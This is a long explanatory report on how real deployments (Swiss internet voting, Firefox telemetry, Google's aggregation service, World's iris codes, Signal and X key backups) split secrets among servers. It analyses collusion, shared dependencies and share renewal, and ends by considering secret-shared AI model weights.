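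Publishing the code has helped expose flaws. The Federal Chancellery acknowledges that in 2019, after publication, independent experts found serious flaws that earlier certifications had missed. *Insufficient Signature Validation of the Election Public Key*, a notice about the Swiss software, describes another flaw, found when three outside experts asked how the control components checked the key for encrypting votes. An attacker who controlled the voter's program, the voting server and one control component could have undermined voters' proof that the system had registered their votes correctly. That proof should have held even if an attacker controlled three of the four control components.

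### What operators lose if anyone finds out

Reputation restrains an operator only to the extent that the operator expects its collusion to be discovered. If a scandal would cost it $100 million and it puts the chance of discovery at 1%, its expected loss is $1 million. An operator that cared only about money might therefore collude for any larger sum.

ISRG could lose its donors as well as the trust of browser makers. Accenture could lose other clients if it was caught agreeing to an improper request from Google, but it might never have been caught, and refusing might have lost it a contract immediately. NCI, the government institute that ran a server in the pandemic system, has no customers to lose. A scandal could end its officials' careers and make patients less willing to join its studies, but the institute would probably survive. It would also find it harder than a private organisation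 to resist pressure from its own government.

Collusion leaves no trace in the protocol, so it has to be exposed in some other way, such as by an employee reporting it or somebody using the secret information carelessly. If Danisco had seemed to know each farmer's lowest acceptable price during negotiations, the growers' association might have become suspicious. A company that used people's browsing histories only for internal research would be much less likely to raise suspicion.

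Operators can make discovery more likely by keeping good logs. At Swiss Post, administrators reach a control component through another computer, which records everything they do and sends the records to a monitoring system they can't alter. This would probably catch a curious administrator, but it offers less protection if Swiss Post's management wants the data, because the company also controls the logs.

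### Court orders

An operator that obeys a court order has little reason to fear for its reputation, and a valid order normally overrides a contractual promise to keep data secret. Court orders can expose both operators' data without the two cooperating with each other, and either may be unaware that the other has received an order.

A single court can reach both operators more easily if they are in the same country, as ISRG and Mozilla are. Using operators in different countries may only delay the process, because governments often help one another obtain evidence. In the pandemic system, the US government already held one share of every report through NCI. In principle, it could have read individual answers by compelling only ISRG to hand over its shares, though this would not have shown whose answers they were.

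To read individual reports in Google's system, a government would have needed both parts of the key and the encrypted reports, which the advertising companies stored. It would have had to get these from at least three organisations, unless Google's advertising business had collected the reports itself. The coordinator terms contain no commitment to challenge government orders for this material or to tell anyone about them.

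Operators can protect old data by deleting shares or keys after use, as the Estonian hosts did and Boston's Council could do. However, a court might order an operator to stop deleting new data.

### Whether one share is personal data

Data protection law could in principle punish operators for combining their shares, but in the European Union it covers only personal data, and a single share may not qualify.

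The EU's highest court gave some guidance in September 2025, in a case that followed the 2017 resolution of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments and passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so nobody could tell who had written them without additional information. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

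According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data "in all cases and for every person". For a recipient, the data is personal if that recipient could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies, defines personal data the same way.

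The case wasn't about secret sharing, so applying it to shares takes some guesswork. In the earlier example of a phone's answer split into 37 and 65, the operator holding the 37 can learn the answer only by getting the 65. If the other operator is independent and bound by contract to refuse, the 37 is probably not personal data in the first operator's hands. If one administrator runs both servers, it probably is. (An operator that also records the phone's internet address may hold personal data either way, because the address could identify the user.)

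If this is right, the legal status of a share depends on the non-collusion assumption. An operator with an independent partner may have few legal duties towards the people whose shares it holds. If the two combined their shares, they would have personal data and would probably be breaking the law, but a regulator would have to find out before it could act.

Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collecting organisation's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB therefore couldn't justify not telling people about Deloitte by arguing that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a ministry that collects readable records and later splits them, as in the Estonian student study, may have to tell people who will receive the shares. The position is less clear for Firefox,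 because the browser splits the data before Mozilla receives any of it.

### How the deployments compare

In this table, "none described" means the published accounts mention no such safeguard, though the operators may have had a private arrangement. "Not public" means an agreement exists or very probably exists, but its text is unavailable.

| Deployment | Contract or written rule | Outside check on operators | Server code | What operators could lose |
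|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish sugar auction | None described | None described | None described | The growers' bargaining position; the researchers' reputation |
| Estonian industry survey | None described | None described | Closed | Secrecy of the hosts' own figures |
| Estonian student study | Contract against collusion, with a deletion date | None described, though the regulator reviewed the plan | Reviewed by one host | Reputation |
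| Boston wage study | Non-disclosure agreements with some employers, not public | None described | Public | BU's reputation; money, if employers sued |
| US exposure-notification analytics | States' contracts with MITRE, not public | None described | Public for ISRG | ISRG's standing with browser makers; public trust in NCI |
| Firefox telemetry | Not public | None described | Public for ISRG | ISRG's standing with browser makers |
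| Google's Aggregation Service | Terms for advertising companies public; Accenture's contract not public | NCC Group's audit, before Accenture started | Public, with attestation of the program that read reports | Accenture's other clients |
| iCloud Private Relay | Not public | None described | None described | Apple's and its partners' reputations |
| Swiss internet voting | Federal ordinance | Repeated examinations, with published reports | Public, with evidence of how Swiss Post built and installed it | Authorisation for further trials |

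## What did supposedly independent servers still have in common?

A common dependency is anything that several supposedly independent servers all rely on. It can expose users' data even when every operator keeps its promises. In the Estonian industry survey, three companies relied on one administrator, who could have rebuilt every figure. A shared program, key or cloud company can create the same weakness.

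Even a fairly reliable shared component can add more risk than the servers themselves. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of two servers, and success at one doesn't help with the other, the chance of getting both shares is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If both servers also run the same program, and it has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that opens them both, the total risk rises to about 1.25%, four-fifths of which comes from the shared program.

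More effort on the servers then achieves little. If the operators halve the risk at each server, the total falls only to about 1.06%. Adding a third server, so that an attacker needs all three shares, brings it to 1.01%. Halving the risk from the shared program brings it to 0.75%. (Splitting the data is still worthwhile, because a single server running this program would leak about 6% of the time.)

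### The program that splits the data

The client is the hardest dependency to remove, because some program has to handle the data before it is split. In three deployments, the client's supplier also had another role in the system. Mozilla supplies the client for Firefox and runs an aggregator. Apple and Google supplied it for the pandemic system and received both encrypted shares. Boston University supplied the web page that masked employers' payroll figures, and stored the masked figures along with the encrypted masks.

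Outsiders can check some clients more easily than others. Firefox's source code is public, and Apple and Google point to published code for the Android client. A web page is harder to check because the server sends a new copy on every visit. BU could have sent one employer an altered page, and unless someone had saved that page, outsiders would have had little to examine afterwards.

A client can also expose data by accident if its random numbers are predictable. In the pandemic system, ISRG's shares were numbers generated from a random 32-byte seed, and NCI's shares were the answers minus those numbers. NCI could not have guessed a properly random seed, but if a faulty phone had chosen from only a million possible seeds, NCI could have tried them all. Adding the numbers from the right seed to NCI's shares would have produced a row of 0s and 1s, while a wrong seed would almost always have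 produced large random numbers. NCI could therefore have identified the right seed and read the answers without ISRG's help. There is no sign that this happened, but choosing different operators would not have prevented it.

### The program on the servers

NCI probably ran ISRG's software in the pandemic system. Apple and Google describe ISRG's program as the open-source implementation of "the aggregation server" and mention no other. The stronger evidence is Geoghegan's explanation that the program had to work on two clouds because the two aggregators would be on different ones. ISRG would have had little reason to support both clouds if NCI had been writing its own program. However, the partners do not name the program that NCI ran in any of their published accounts.

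If NCI did use the program, the servers' independence also depended on how NCI installed it. ISRG published ready-to-run packages, which an automated process on GitHub built and uploaded to Docker Hub, a public package library. An operator that installed these instead of building its own copy would have relied on ISRG's accounts at both services. Somebody who took over those accounts could have put the same malicious program on both servers.

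The two servers in Firefox's current system may also run the same software. According to Pitman, ISRG's Janus software includes a client, a collector and an aggregator, so it could fill every role in the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). Mozilla's descriptions of its own aggregator don't seem to name the software it runs. No one seems to have counted how often both aggregators in a DAP system run Janus, but it is probably common, because the two servers have to support the same draft of a changing protocol and using the same program makes that easier.

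A shared program that many people have reviewed may have fewer faults than two separate programs that few people have reviewed. But to protect privacy better than the two separate programs, it has to be much less likely to have a serious flaw than either of them. If two separately written programs each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw, both will be flawed 0.25% of the time, so a shared program is safer only if its own chance is below 0.25%.

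However, a shared program is better than two separate ones when a fault on one server is enough to do damage, such as by producing a wrong total. The shared program has a 5% chance of being flawed, while there is an almost 10% chance that at least one of two separate programs is flawed.

Separate programs are also less independent than this sum implies, because two teams that follow the same standard will both copy its mistakes and may both misread the same difficult passage.

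Switzerland's voting system, whose control components may all run the same software, shows both the risk and the benefit of sharing it. When the components failed to check a key properly, the honest ones offered no protection against a dishonest one, presumably because they all made the same faulty check. But outside experts found the problem by examining a published program. They would have had much more to examine if each component had run a different program.

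DAP allows a compromise in which operators write separate programs and test them against a common specification. Geoghegan expects this testing to catch many problems before two organisations connect their servers. Writing and maintaining a second program is still extra work, which a reluctant second operator is unlikely to want to do.

### The keys

In the pandemic system, Apple's certificate authority certified both aggregators' keys. There is no report of a false certificate, so we can only infer from the design what one would have allowed.

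A false certificate for ISRG alone would have been of little use to an attacker, since ISRG's shares are just random numbers. The attacker would have needed false certificates for both aggregators, or a false certificate for one and the cooperation of the other. The attacker would then have had to get the certificates onto phones and obtain the reports those phones sent.

Apple could have done all of this for iPhones, because it controlled the authority and the phones' software and ran the server that received the reports. It could have read the shares, re-encrypted them with the genuine keys and passed them on, and the totals would still have been correct. It would have learned more than ISRG and NCI could have by colluding, because the reports reached Apple with the phones' IP addresses.

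Only the noise would then have protected users, and the amount of noise depended on a setting, ε, that phones received along with the certificates. At the official value of 8, a phone flipped about one bit in 3,000. If somebody had changed it to 20, phones would have flipped about one bit in 485 million, which is almost no noise.

Apple could have changed the iPhone's software more easily than it could have used false certificates. To use them on Android phones, it would probably have needed Google's help, because Google ran the server that received those phones' reports. The greater danger of the shared authority was probably that someone else would attack it. A thief with its signing key could have created both certificates, but would also have needed a way to deliver them and collect the reports.

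A DAP client that fetches the aggregators' keys over the web doesn't rely on Apple, but it relies on every certificate authority it accepts for websites. Mozilla's *Protecting Firefox users following the compromise of eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) describes an October 2026 report that private keys for eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, one such authority, had been compromised. An attacker with these keys could issue false certificates for other people's websites. If the attacker could also intercept a DAP client's connections, they could pose as both aggregators, supply their own encryption keys and read both shares.

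Mozilla blocked the eMudhra certificates through a central list that it sends to Firefox. An app that fetches aggregators' keys would need its own way to receive notice of such a compromise. Firefox's DAP reports are less vulnerable because the browser's settings already contain both aggregators' keys, but this makes the reports depend on Mozilla again.

ISRG runs both an aggregator and Let's Encrypt, whose certificates browsers accept, so it could technically issue a false certificate for the other aggregator's web address. To use it, ISRG would also have to intercept clients' connections, and the public logs of web certificates would probably expose the false certificate.

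### The clouds

ISRG's engineers put the pandemic system's aggregators on two clouds so that no single host could read both shares. Google's coordinators each held part of a decryption key, but Google arranged them by cloud. Those on Amazon's cloud served advertising companies that used Amazon, and those on Google's cloud served companies that used Google, so one cloud company apparently hosted both parts of each key.

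The trusted execution environments (TEEs) were supposed to keep that company from reading the keys. But Google acknowledged in its feedback report for mid-2024 that current TEEs don't defend against all physical attacks, and that it relied on Amazon's and its own cloud's safeguards against their employees. In 2022, members of a web standards group had discussed spreading coordinators across several clouds. One member was content with this as long as it remained optional, according to a comment that eriktaubeneck (2022) reposted in *Should we include a mitigation for running coordinators across multiple cloud providers?* The same member noted that Google's deployment already put the "root of trust in the cloud operator".

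On 8 May 2024 Google went further and proposed running the coordinators for everyone on a single platform. It asked for comments in "Feedback on consolidating Coordinator Services", an issue in a public repository of WICG, a community group that develops early web proposals. Google said that adding another cloud took a lot of engineering work, and that with only one platform to support, its engineers could spend more time making the service reliable. It expected little extra delay or cost.

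The change would have required an advertising company on the other cloud to trust one more company. Its own cloud would still have run the program that read the reports, while a second cloud would have held both parts of the key. A serious failure at either cloud might have exposed the reports. A failure at the second cloud would also have affected every advertising company's reports at once, not only those of its own customers.

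There seems to have been little public debate about this. Google's feedback report lists 12 comments on Aggregation Service. They cover matters such as installation scripts and error messages, and none concerns the consolidation. Most of the people following these discussions probably worked for advertising companies, which had good reason to want a more reliable service. The main risk fell on people browsing the web, who were unlikely to read the issue.

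Google carried out at least part of the plan. Its status page lists as available a cross-cloud service that records which reports the program has counted, but lists cross-cloud key services only as expected in the first half of 2025. Sharing the record is less dangerous than sharing the keys, because someone who could reset the record might be able to count the same reports repeatedly but couldn't decrypt them. It is unclear whether the keys had moved by October 2025, when Chavez announced the end of the browser tools that produced the reports.

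### Money and the same outside operator

An operator may be less willing to refuse a request from its funder, though funding doesn't let the funder read the operator's shares. Mozilla was a founding sponsor of ISRG, according to ISRG's *About Internet Security Research Group*, and ISRG's eight board members include Vicky Chin of Mozilla and David Nalley of Amazon. Mozilla also lists ISRG's Divvi Up service among its providers of analytics and data management. A service provider normally does what its customer asks, but ISRG has to be ready to refuse if Mozilla asks for the shares ISRG holds.

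Advertising companies have also supported ISRG. Meta and Google were among its early sponsors (ISRG, *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a “one-and-done” project*), and Meta later helped fund Divvi Up (ISRG, *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*). Mozilla chose ISRG as its partner for Firefox's advertising experiment, which Mozilla meant to run only on its own websites. If ISRG did the same job for a system that Meta and Google used, it would be protecting users' data from two of its donors.

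Google also joined a funding round of more than $1 million for Divvi Up (Fernelius, 2022, *ISRG raises more than $1M for advancing Divvi Up*). The Open Tech Fund gave $845,444, and two foundations gave $40,000 each. If there were no other donors, Google gave at least about $75,000. The pandemic system was still running at the time, so Google was funding the operator of one aggregator while hosting the other on its cloud and receiving Android users' encrypted reports.

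This is only a modest reason for concern, because most of the money in that round came from a funder whose president emphasised protecting people in repressive internet environments. A more realistic worry than bribery is that ISRG might too readily accept small changes that a major supporter wanted, such as a lower minimum group size. Users also don't pay the second operator, so someone else has to fund it.

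Google paid Accenture, which was a more direct tie. Accenture's announcement of the contract doesn't give the sum, but it was probably small for such a large company, which would have made it easier for Accenture to refuse an improper request. But the managers responsible for the contract may have cared much more about losing it than the company as a whole did.

ISRG has also been the outside operator for systems that otherwise have little in common, including the pandemic analytics and Firefox telemetry. Sharing an outside operator doesn't make the two servers within any one system less independent of each other. Suppose ten subscribers each run one server, and every operator has an independent 5% chance of a break-in. Each system has a 0.25% chance of losing both shares, whether ISRG serves all ten or each has its own outside partner. But a break-in at ISRG would leave all ten systems relying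 on their subscribers' servers alone at the same time. Holding shares of so many people's data also makes ISRG a more attractive target, so its actual risk of a break-in may grow with each subscriber.

### Old data and new data

Some of these dependencies could expose data that people handed over long ago, and others only what they send after something goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Reports already sent | Later reports |
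|---|---|---|
| The client's supplier changes it to copy the data before the split | Still protected | Exposed |
| The client's random numbers were predictable | Exposed if an operator kept the right share | Exposed until the supplier fixes the client |
| An attacker gets false certificates for both aggregators | Still protected, because the client used genuine keys | Exposed if the attacker also obtains the reports |
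| Both servers install the same malicious update | Exposed if the servers still hold the shares | Exposed |
| A cloud company that hosts both servers reads their data | Exposed if shares remain on the servers or in backups | Exposed |
| A funder persuades an operator to hand over its shares | Exposed to a funder with the other shares, if the operator kept its own | Exposed while the cooperation lasts |

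The table covers only the reports, and the client may have access to other old data. For example, Firefox stores the user's browsing history, so a malicious version could upload years of it even if every earlier report stayed secret. BU's web page, by contrast, could have copied only what an employer entered into it.

Advertising companies stored the encrypted reports, so Google's coordinators couldn't protect old reports by deleting them. According to Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service*, the coordinators held the private keys that could decrypt these reports, and the same key service supplied keys for a separate system of advertising auctions. Anyone who stole both parts of an old key could have read every surviving report encrypted with it. Destroying old keys would have prevented this, but the companies then couldn't have gotten totals from reports they hadn't yet processed.

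## Has a secret that must last for years been split between operators?

Most of the operators described so far could delete their shares fairly soon. The Estonian hosts deleted theirs when their study ended, and Firefox's aggregators need each report only until they have added it to a total. A secret that stays in use for years is harder to protect, because a thief who has stolen one share has years to steal another.

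Suppose two operators each hold a share of a secret, and a thief has an independent 5% chance per year of stealing each share unnoticed. Over ten years, the thief has a 40% chance of stealing each share and a 16% chance of stealing both. If the operators switched to new shares of the same secret every year and deleted the old ones, the thief would need both shares from the same year. The chance of that would be 0.25% a year, or about 2.5% over ten years.

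World, a digital identity project, has kept people's biometric data in split form since 2024, with outside organisations running the servers. The messaging services Signal and X have also split long-lived keys, but each company ran all the servers itself.

### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises so that nobody can register twice. A device called an orb turns each scan into an iris code of 12,800 bits. World must compare each new code with every registered one, so it can't delete the old codes. People can't change their irises, so the damage from a leak would be permanent.

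*Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes how the system compares two codes. The orb produces a mask with each code, marking bits that are too unreliable to use. The system counts the remaining positions where the codes differ (their Hamming distance). Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so a small enough distance counts as a match. To avoid missing a match, the system also checks 31 slightly different rotations of the new code against the whole database.

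Servers can do this on shares. If a and b are two bits, a + b − 2ab is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0, and three servers hold shares of each modulo 101, with a threshold of two:

| | Share of a | Share of b | a + b − 2ab, computed from the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 41 | 7 | 80 |
| Server 2 | 81 | 14 | 49 |
| Server 3 | 20 | 21 | 9 |

The three results lie on a parabola, and its height at zero is 3 × 80 − 3 × 49 + 9 = 102, or 1 modulo 101, so the bits differ. With a large enough modulus, each server can add up its results for all 12,800 positions before sending anything to the others, which saves a lot of communication. The servers can then compare the hidden distance with the limit and reveal only whether there was a match. World's actual protocol is more elaborate.

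The computation is still large. World's current system, launched in May 2025, runs mainly on Nvidia H100 chips and can make up to 50 million comparisons a second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). By March 2026, World ID covered nearly 18 million people (Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow*). Comparing one new code with all of theirs at 31 rotations takes about 560 million comparisons, which would take 11 seconds at full speed if each rotation counts separately.

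### Who holds the iris shares

World first split its iris codes in 2024, using software it had developed with TACEO, a cryptography company. It moved the existing codes to the new system, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*, and deleted the old system, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*.

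The arrangement changed within months. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a notice about a security audit completed that November, reports that the second version used three nodes (each one operator's server or group of servers) instead of two, and a different sharing method.

Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names four operators for the 2025 system: the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's technology, runs a node.

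It is unclear how four organisations fit a protocol that had three nodes six months earlier. Biometric Update also reports that Nethermind stores the database of anonymised iris data. If this means only Nethermind's own shares, it is unremarkable, but an organisation that stored every node's shares could rebuild the iris codes by itself.

Any two of the three shares are probably enough to recover the secret, as is usual when three servers multiply shares. If so, and if the original version needed both of its shares, adding the third node weakened privacy. With the same 5% annual risk per operator as before, a thief would have a 35% chance of holding at least two shares after ten years, or 7% if the operators renewed their shares every year.

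World's public accounts don't explain how it recruited the operators, who pays for their hardware or what contracts bind them. Choosing universities in three countries has clear advantages, since no single court can easily reach them all and each university cares far more about its reputation than about World. But the operators have no iris data of their own to protect, and they probably all run software that World commissioned. *Biometric security at any scale*, by the contractor Inversed Tech, describes several organisations working together on the server programs.

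The group may have changed again. In March 2026 TACEO launched a network for private computation, whose operators include Nethermind and a faculty of the Czech Technical University in Prague (The Next Web (2026)). Biometric Update describes the network as the infrastructure behind World ID. But TACEO gives each service on the network separate keys, data and governance, so an operator doesn't necessarily hold iris shares.

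### Signal's three clouds

The messaging app Signal encrypts conversations so that the company can't read them. Users who lose their phones can recover a key with a PIN to get back their contacts, groups and settings. A short PIN is easy to guess, so the system has to limit the number of guesses, even if the attacker works for Signal.

Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe SVR3, Signal's third design for key recovery. They considered splitting the key between organisations, but concluded that finding reliable and trustworthy ones is "difficult and expensive". Signal instead rented trusted execution environments (TEEs) from three cloud companies, using Intel's on Microsoft's cloud, AMD's on Google's, and Amazon's on Amazon's own.

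To recover a key, a phone does roughly this:

1. It checks that each TEE is running a program that the app recognises.
2. It hides the PIN with a random number, much as an iPhone hides its Private Relay tokens, and sends the result to all three TEEs.
3. Each TEE combines what it receives with a secret number that it keeps for that user, and sends back the answer.
4. The phone removes the random number and uses the three answers to unlock the shares of its key.

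The TEEs don't learn the PIN or whether it was right. Each one deletes the user's secret number after a fixed number of requests, say 20. Each guess uses one request at every TEE, so an attacker gets 20 guesses. If any two of the three TEEs were enough for a guess, the attacker could spread the 60 requests over different pairs and make 30 guesses.

An attacker who broke into two of the clouds and their TEEs would still face this limit. Breaking into all three would remove it and let the attacker try every four-digit PIN almost immediately.

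Signal was the only operator. It started and stopped the machines, wrote their software and supplied the app. Splitting the secret protected users from a flaw in one maker's hardware or a dishonest cloud company. Protection from Signal itself depended on the TEEs and on people checking the published code, because no second organisation could refuse a request from Signal's management.

Keeping the three suppliers separate required a change to SVR3. Signal's *Releases*, the notes for its software library, record that SVR3 dropped support for the AMD system on Microsoft's cloud when it added the version on Google's. If the AMD system had stayed on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would have hosted two of the three parts.

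A test deployment of the system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month to run, or a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a key took about a third of a second.

SVR3 is no longer in use. In July 2024 Connell and colleagues reported that an initial version had reached millions of users and that the full system was "in the process of deployment". On 31 January 2025 Signal removed a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, describing the field as deprecated. *Releases*, the release notes for the company Beeper's copy of Signal's library, lists "Completely remove SVR3 support" under a version from March 2025. Two months later, Signal's library added new TEEs for SVR2, the older system, which doesn't split keys between different makes of TEE.

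Signal doesn't seem to have published a reason. Maintenance may have been a bigger obstacle than the cost of the servers, because running three kinds of TEE means keeping up with security problems in each, and a failure at any one cloud would interrupt recovery. It is unclear whether the part of SVR3 that reached millions of users included the three-way split, because SVR2 already used some of the same software. The design is therefore good evidence that such a split is affordable, but almost no evidence about whether one can be kept running for years.

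### X's encrypted chat

X, formerly Twitter, launched a new encrypted chat service in June 2025. A user's private key can unlock the encrypted conversations that X stores. To let people use several devices, X backs up this key with Juicebox, an open-source protocol that splits a key between servers called realms and releases the shares to someone who knows the passcode.

Connell and colleagues describe Juicebox as spreading trust across organisations, but X used the protocol without involving any others. In *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that X kept the private keys on its own servers, and he calls this the system's major vulnerability. If all three realms were ordinary servers, X could have read the shares they held and combined them.

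The danger was smaller if the shares were in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that can enforce a limit on guesses. On 10 June Green added that an engineering lead at X had said some of the realms used HSMs. Users had no good way to confirm this. Garrett, in *Twitter's new encrypted DMs aren't better than the old ones*, advised them to use Signal instead. Green wanted a full audit by someone reputable before trusting the service, according to TechCrunch's *X is now offering me end-to-end encrypted chat*.

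X's *Cryptography primer*, as of August 2026, confirms that X still operates all three realms. Two use HSMs and one does not. Any two shares are enough to recover a key, so every recovery involves at least one HSM. X also says it has publicly documented the HSMs' software and the procedure for setting up their keys.

Each realm deletes its share after 20 wrong guesses, but an insider at X might be able to make more. Someone who controlled the ordinary server could remove its limit and pair it with each HSM in turn, which by the reasoning above would allow about 40 guesses. That would still give only a 0.4% chance of finding a random four-digit passcode.

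A flaw in the HSMs would be more serious. The two HSM realms together hold enough shares, and they appear to use the same software and setup procedure, so one mistake could expose both. Signal used three different makes of hardware to prevent this. According to Connell and colleagues, Juicebox also mixes the passcode into the final encryption key. A thief with two shares would therefore still have to guess the passcode, but no device would limit the guesses.

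X's servers also tell the app which realms to use. A dishonest X could send a new user the addresses of three ordinary servers, and the primer doesn't describe any check in the app that would detect this. Signal hard-codes the list of TEE programs its app will accept, so an outsider can at least inspect the list.

### Replacing an operator

Over several years, some operator will probably close, lose interest or become untrustworthy. The others can replace it without rebuilding the secret. Suppose the secret is 1, three operators hold the shares 41, 81 and 20, and the third one leaves. The first two could recover the secret by calculating 2 × 41 − 81. Instead, they do the following:

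1. The first operator splits 2 × 41, or 82, into three new shares, say 92, 1 and 11.
2. The second operator splits −81, which is 20 modulo 101, into 25, 30 and 35.
3. They give one share from each set to every member of the new group, including the replacement. Each member adds its two numbers, so the group now holds 16, 31 and 46.

These are heights on a new line, 1 + 15x, that still has the secret at zero. The departed operator's 20 is not on this line. If that operator colluded with the first operator and combined the 20 with the new 16, they would get 14 instead of the secret, 1.

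But if the first operator had kept its old 41, the two of them could still recover the 1. The remaining operators therefore have to delete their old shares, including any in backups, and the departed one should do the same. Nobody can verify the deletion from outside. A contract can require it, as the Estonian one did, but a former operator has less reason to worry about losing the work.

World faced this problem when it went from two nodes to three. It needed to keep the existing iris codes and had deleted the earlier database, so the old nodes presumably converted their shares by some such method. The public accounts don't describe how they did it or what happened to the old shares. If both original operators kept their old shares, they could still rebuild every code registered before the change.

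A TEE couldn't pass its data to a new version of the program, so when Signal released one, the updated app on the user's phone recovered the user's key, if it didn't already have a copy, and stored it again on the new servers. An app update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, so the old and new servers had to run side by side for that long. Connell and colleagues explain in the longer version of their paper that users could also switch to a new key periodically, and that the system deleted the old one.

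World can't rely on its users in this way, because someone who wanted to register a second time would not bring their old iris code to the new system.

| | World | Signal's SVR3 | X's encrypted chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Outside organisations | Signal alone, on three clouds | X alone |
| Shares needed | Probably two of three | All three | Two of three |
| Who can replace a server's operator or supplier | No public rule | Signal | X |
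| Renewal of shares | None described | Through the app, with periodic new keys | None described; the app stores shares once, when the user creates an account |
| If one server disappears | Comparisons probably stop, but the other two can create a replacement share | Recovery stops; phones that still have the key make a new backup | Recovery continues, with no spare |

Signal's users could lose data only if they lost their phones after one cloud failed and before the move to new servers. World is more vulnerable to losing an operator. Two shares are enough to rebuild an iris code, but the usual way of multiplying shares needs all three servers, so one operator could halt new registrations by leaving without notice.

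Whoever chooses the replacements could also weaken the system gradually. If World replaced two independent operators with friendly ones over several years, the friendly pair could read every code without any existing operator having agreed to collude. The remaining operators can prevent this by refusing to create shares for a newcomer they don't trust. To do so, they need to understand what a software update does before they install it and have an agreement that lets them refuse.

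## How would secret-shared model weights differ from these cases?

An AI model's weights are a long-lived secret, like World's iris codes, and their owner could protect them in the same way. The owner would split each weight into two secret shares and send one to each of two hosts. A user's device would split each question into shares too. The hosts would compute the answer together and each return a share of it, and the device would add the two shares to get the answer. If everyone followed the protocol and the hosts did not collude, neither host would see the weights, the question or the answer.

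A model's owner would split the weights with its own software, whereas Firefox users have to trust Mozilla's program to split their data honestly. The owner can also keep a complete copy, so losing a host would interrupt the service without destroying the model. Each host would have a veto, as the Estonian tax authority's IT centre did, because neither could run the model without the other.

In most other respects, weights are much harder to protect this way than telemetry.

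### Duration and value

Suppose two operators have a 1% chance of colluding in any given year. If they delete a telemetry report after a day, the chance that they collude while they hold it is about 0.003%. If they hold a model's weights for three years, the chance is about 3%. The telemetry operators are just as likely to collude during those three years, but they would get only the reports they still had and any that arrived later.

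Renewing the shares, which helps against a slow thief, does nothing against operators who collude, because both hold current shares at the same moment.

Collusion over telemetry also yields much less than collusion over model weights would. The two aggregators in the pandemic system would have obtained a long list of bits without names. Two hosts that combined their shares of a model once would have the whole model and could run it, copy it or sell it. The owner could then expose them, delete the remaining shares and hire new hosts, but the old hosts would still have their copy.

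Such a valuable secret also needs a stronger deterrent. The threat of scandal does little to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. An owner might recognise its model if a competitor sold access to it, but probably not if the competitor used it only internally.

Weights do have one advantage over iris codes, which is that they go out of date. A model loses much of its commercial value once better ones are available, so the owner may need to keep it secret for only a few years. (A model that could help someone build a weapon may stay dangerous for longer.)

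### The size of the shares

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB if each weight is a 16-bit number. Shares are larger because they need room to hold the product of two numbers before the hosts round it. If each share is 64 bits, each host stores 560 GB, four times the size of the original model.

A common method for three hosts, called replicated sharing, takes even more space. The owner splits each weight into three numbers that add up to it and gives each host a different pair of them, as with the masks in the Danish auction. Each host stores 1,120 GB, for a total of 3,360 GB, which is 24 times the size of the original.

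An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. Two of them can hold the original model, but a host would need seven for its additive share and 14 for its replicated shares, not counting memory for the computation. For a model with a trillion weights, an additive share would be 8,000 GB and need 100 chips.

### Why the hosts have to communicate at every layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes lists of numbers called activations through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results.

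The activations have to stay secret even if the user doesn't mind the hosts reading the question, because hosts that could read the activations could work out the weights. Suppose, modulo 101, that a weight is 7 and the hosts have the shares 40 and 68. If both hosts can read an activation of 5, the multiplication is easy. The first host multiplies 40 by 5 and gets 99, and the second multiplies 68 by 5 and gets 37. These are shares of 35, the correct product, and the hosts haven't exchanged any messages. But to get a readable activation for the next layer, they would have to combine the shares and read the 35, and dividing it by 5 would give them the weight. Real layers mix thousands of weights, so the hosts would need many activations to work them out, but the principle is the same.

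The hosts therefore have to multiply two secrets. If the weight is w₁ + w₂ and the activation is x₁ + x₂, the product includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither host holds both factors of either term. They can use the trick from *Prio* of subtracting a random number from each secret and revealing the masked result. The weights don't change, so the hosts can reveal the masked weights once and then exchange only masked activations.

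In *Prio*, the phone supplies the random numbers. Many designs for language models instead use a dealer, an extra party that prepares these numbers in advance. Anybody who knows the numbers and sees the hosts' messages can work out the secrets, so the dealer mustn't collude with either host. The model's owner could be the dealer without further risk to the weights, since it already knows them, but users would then have to trust it not to work with a host to read their questions.

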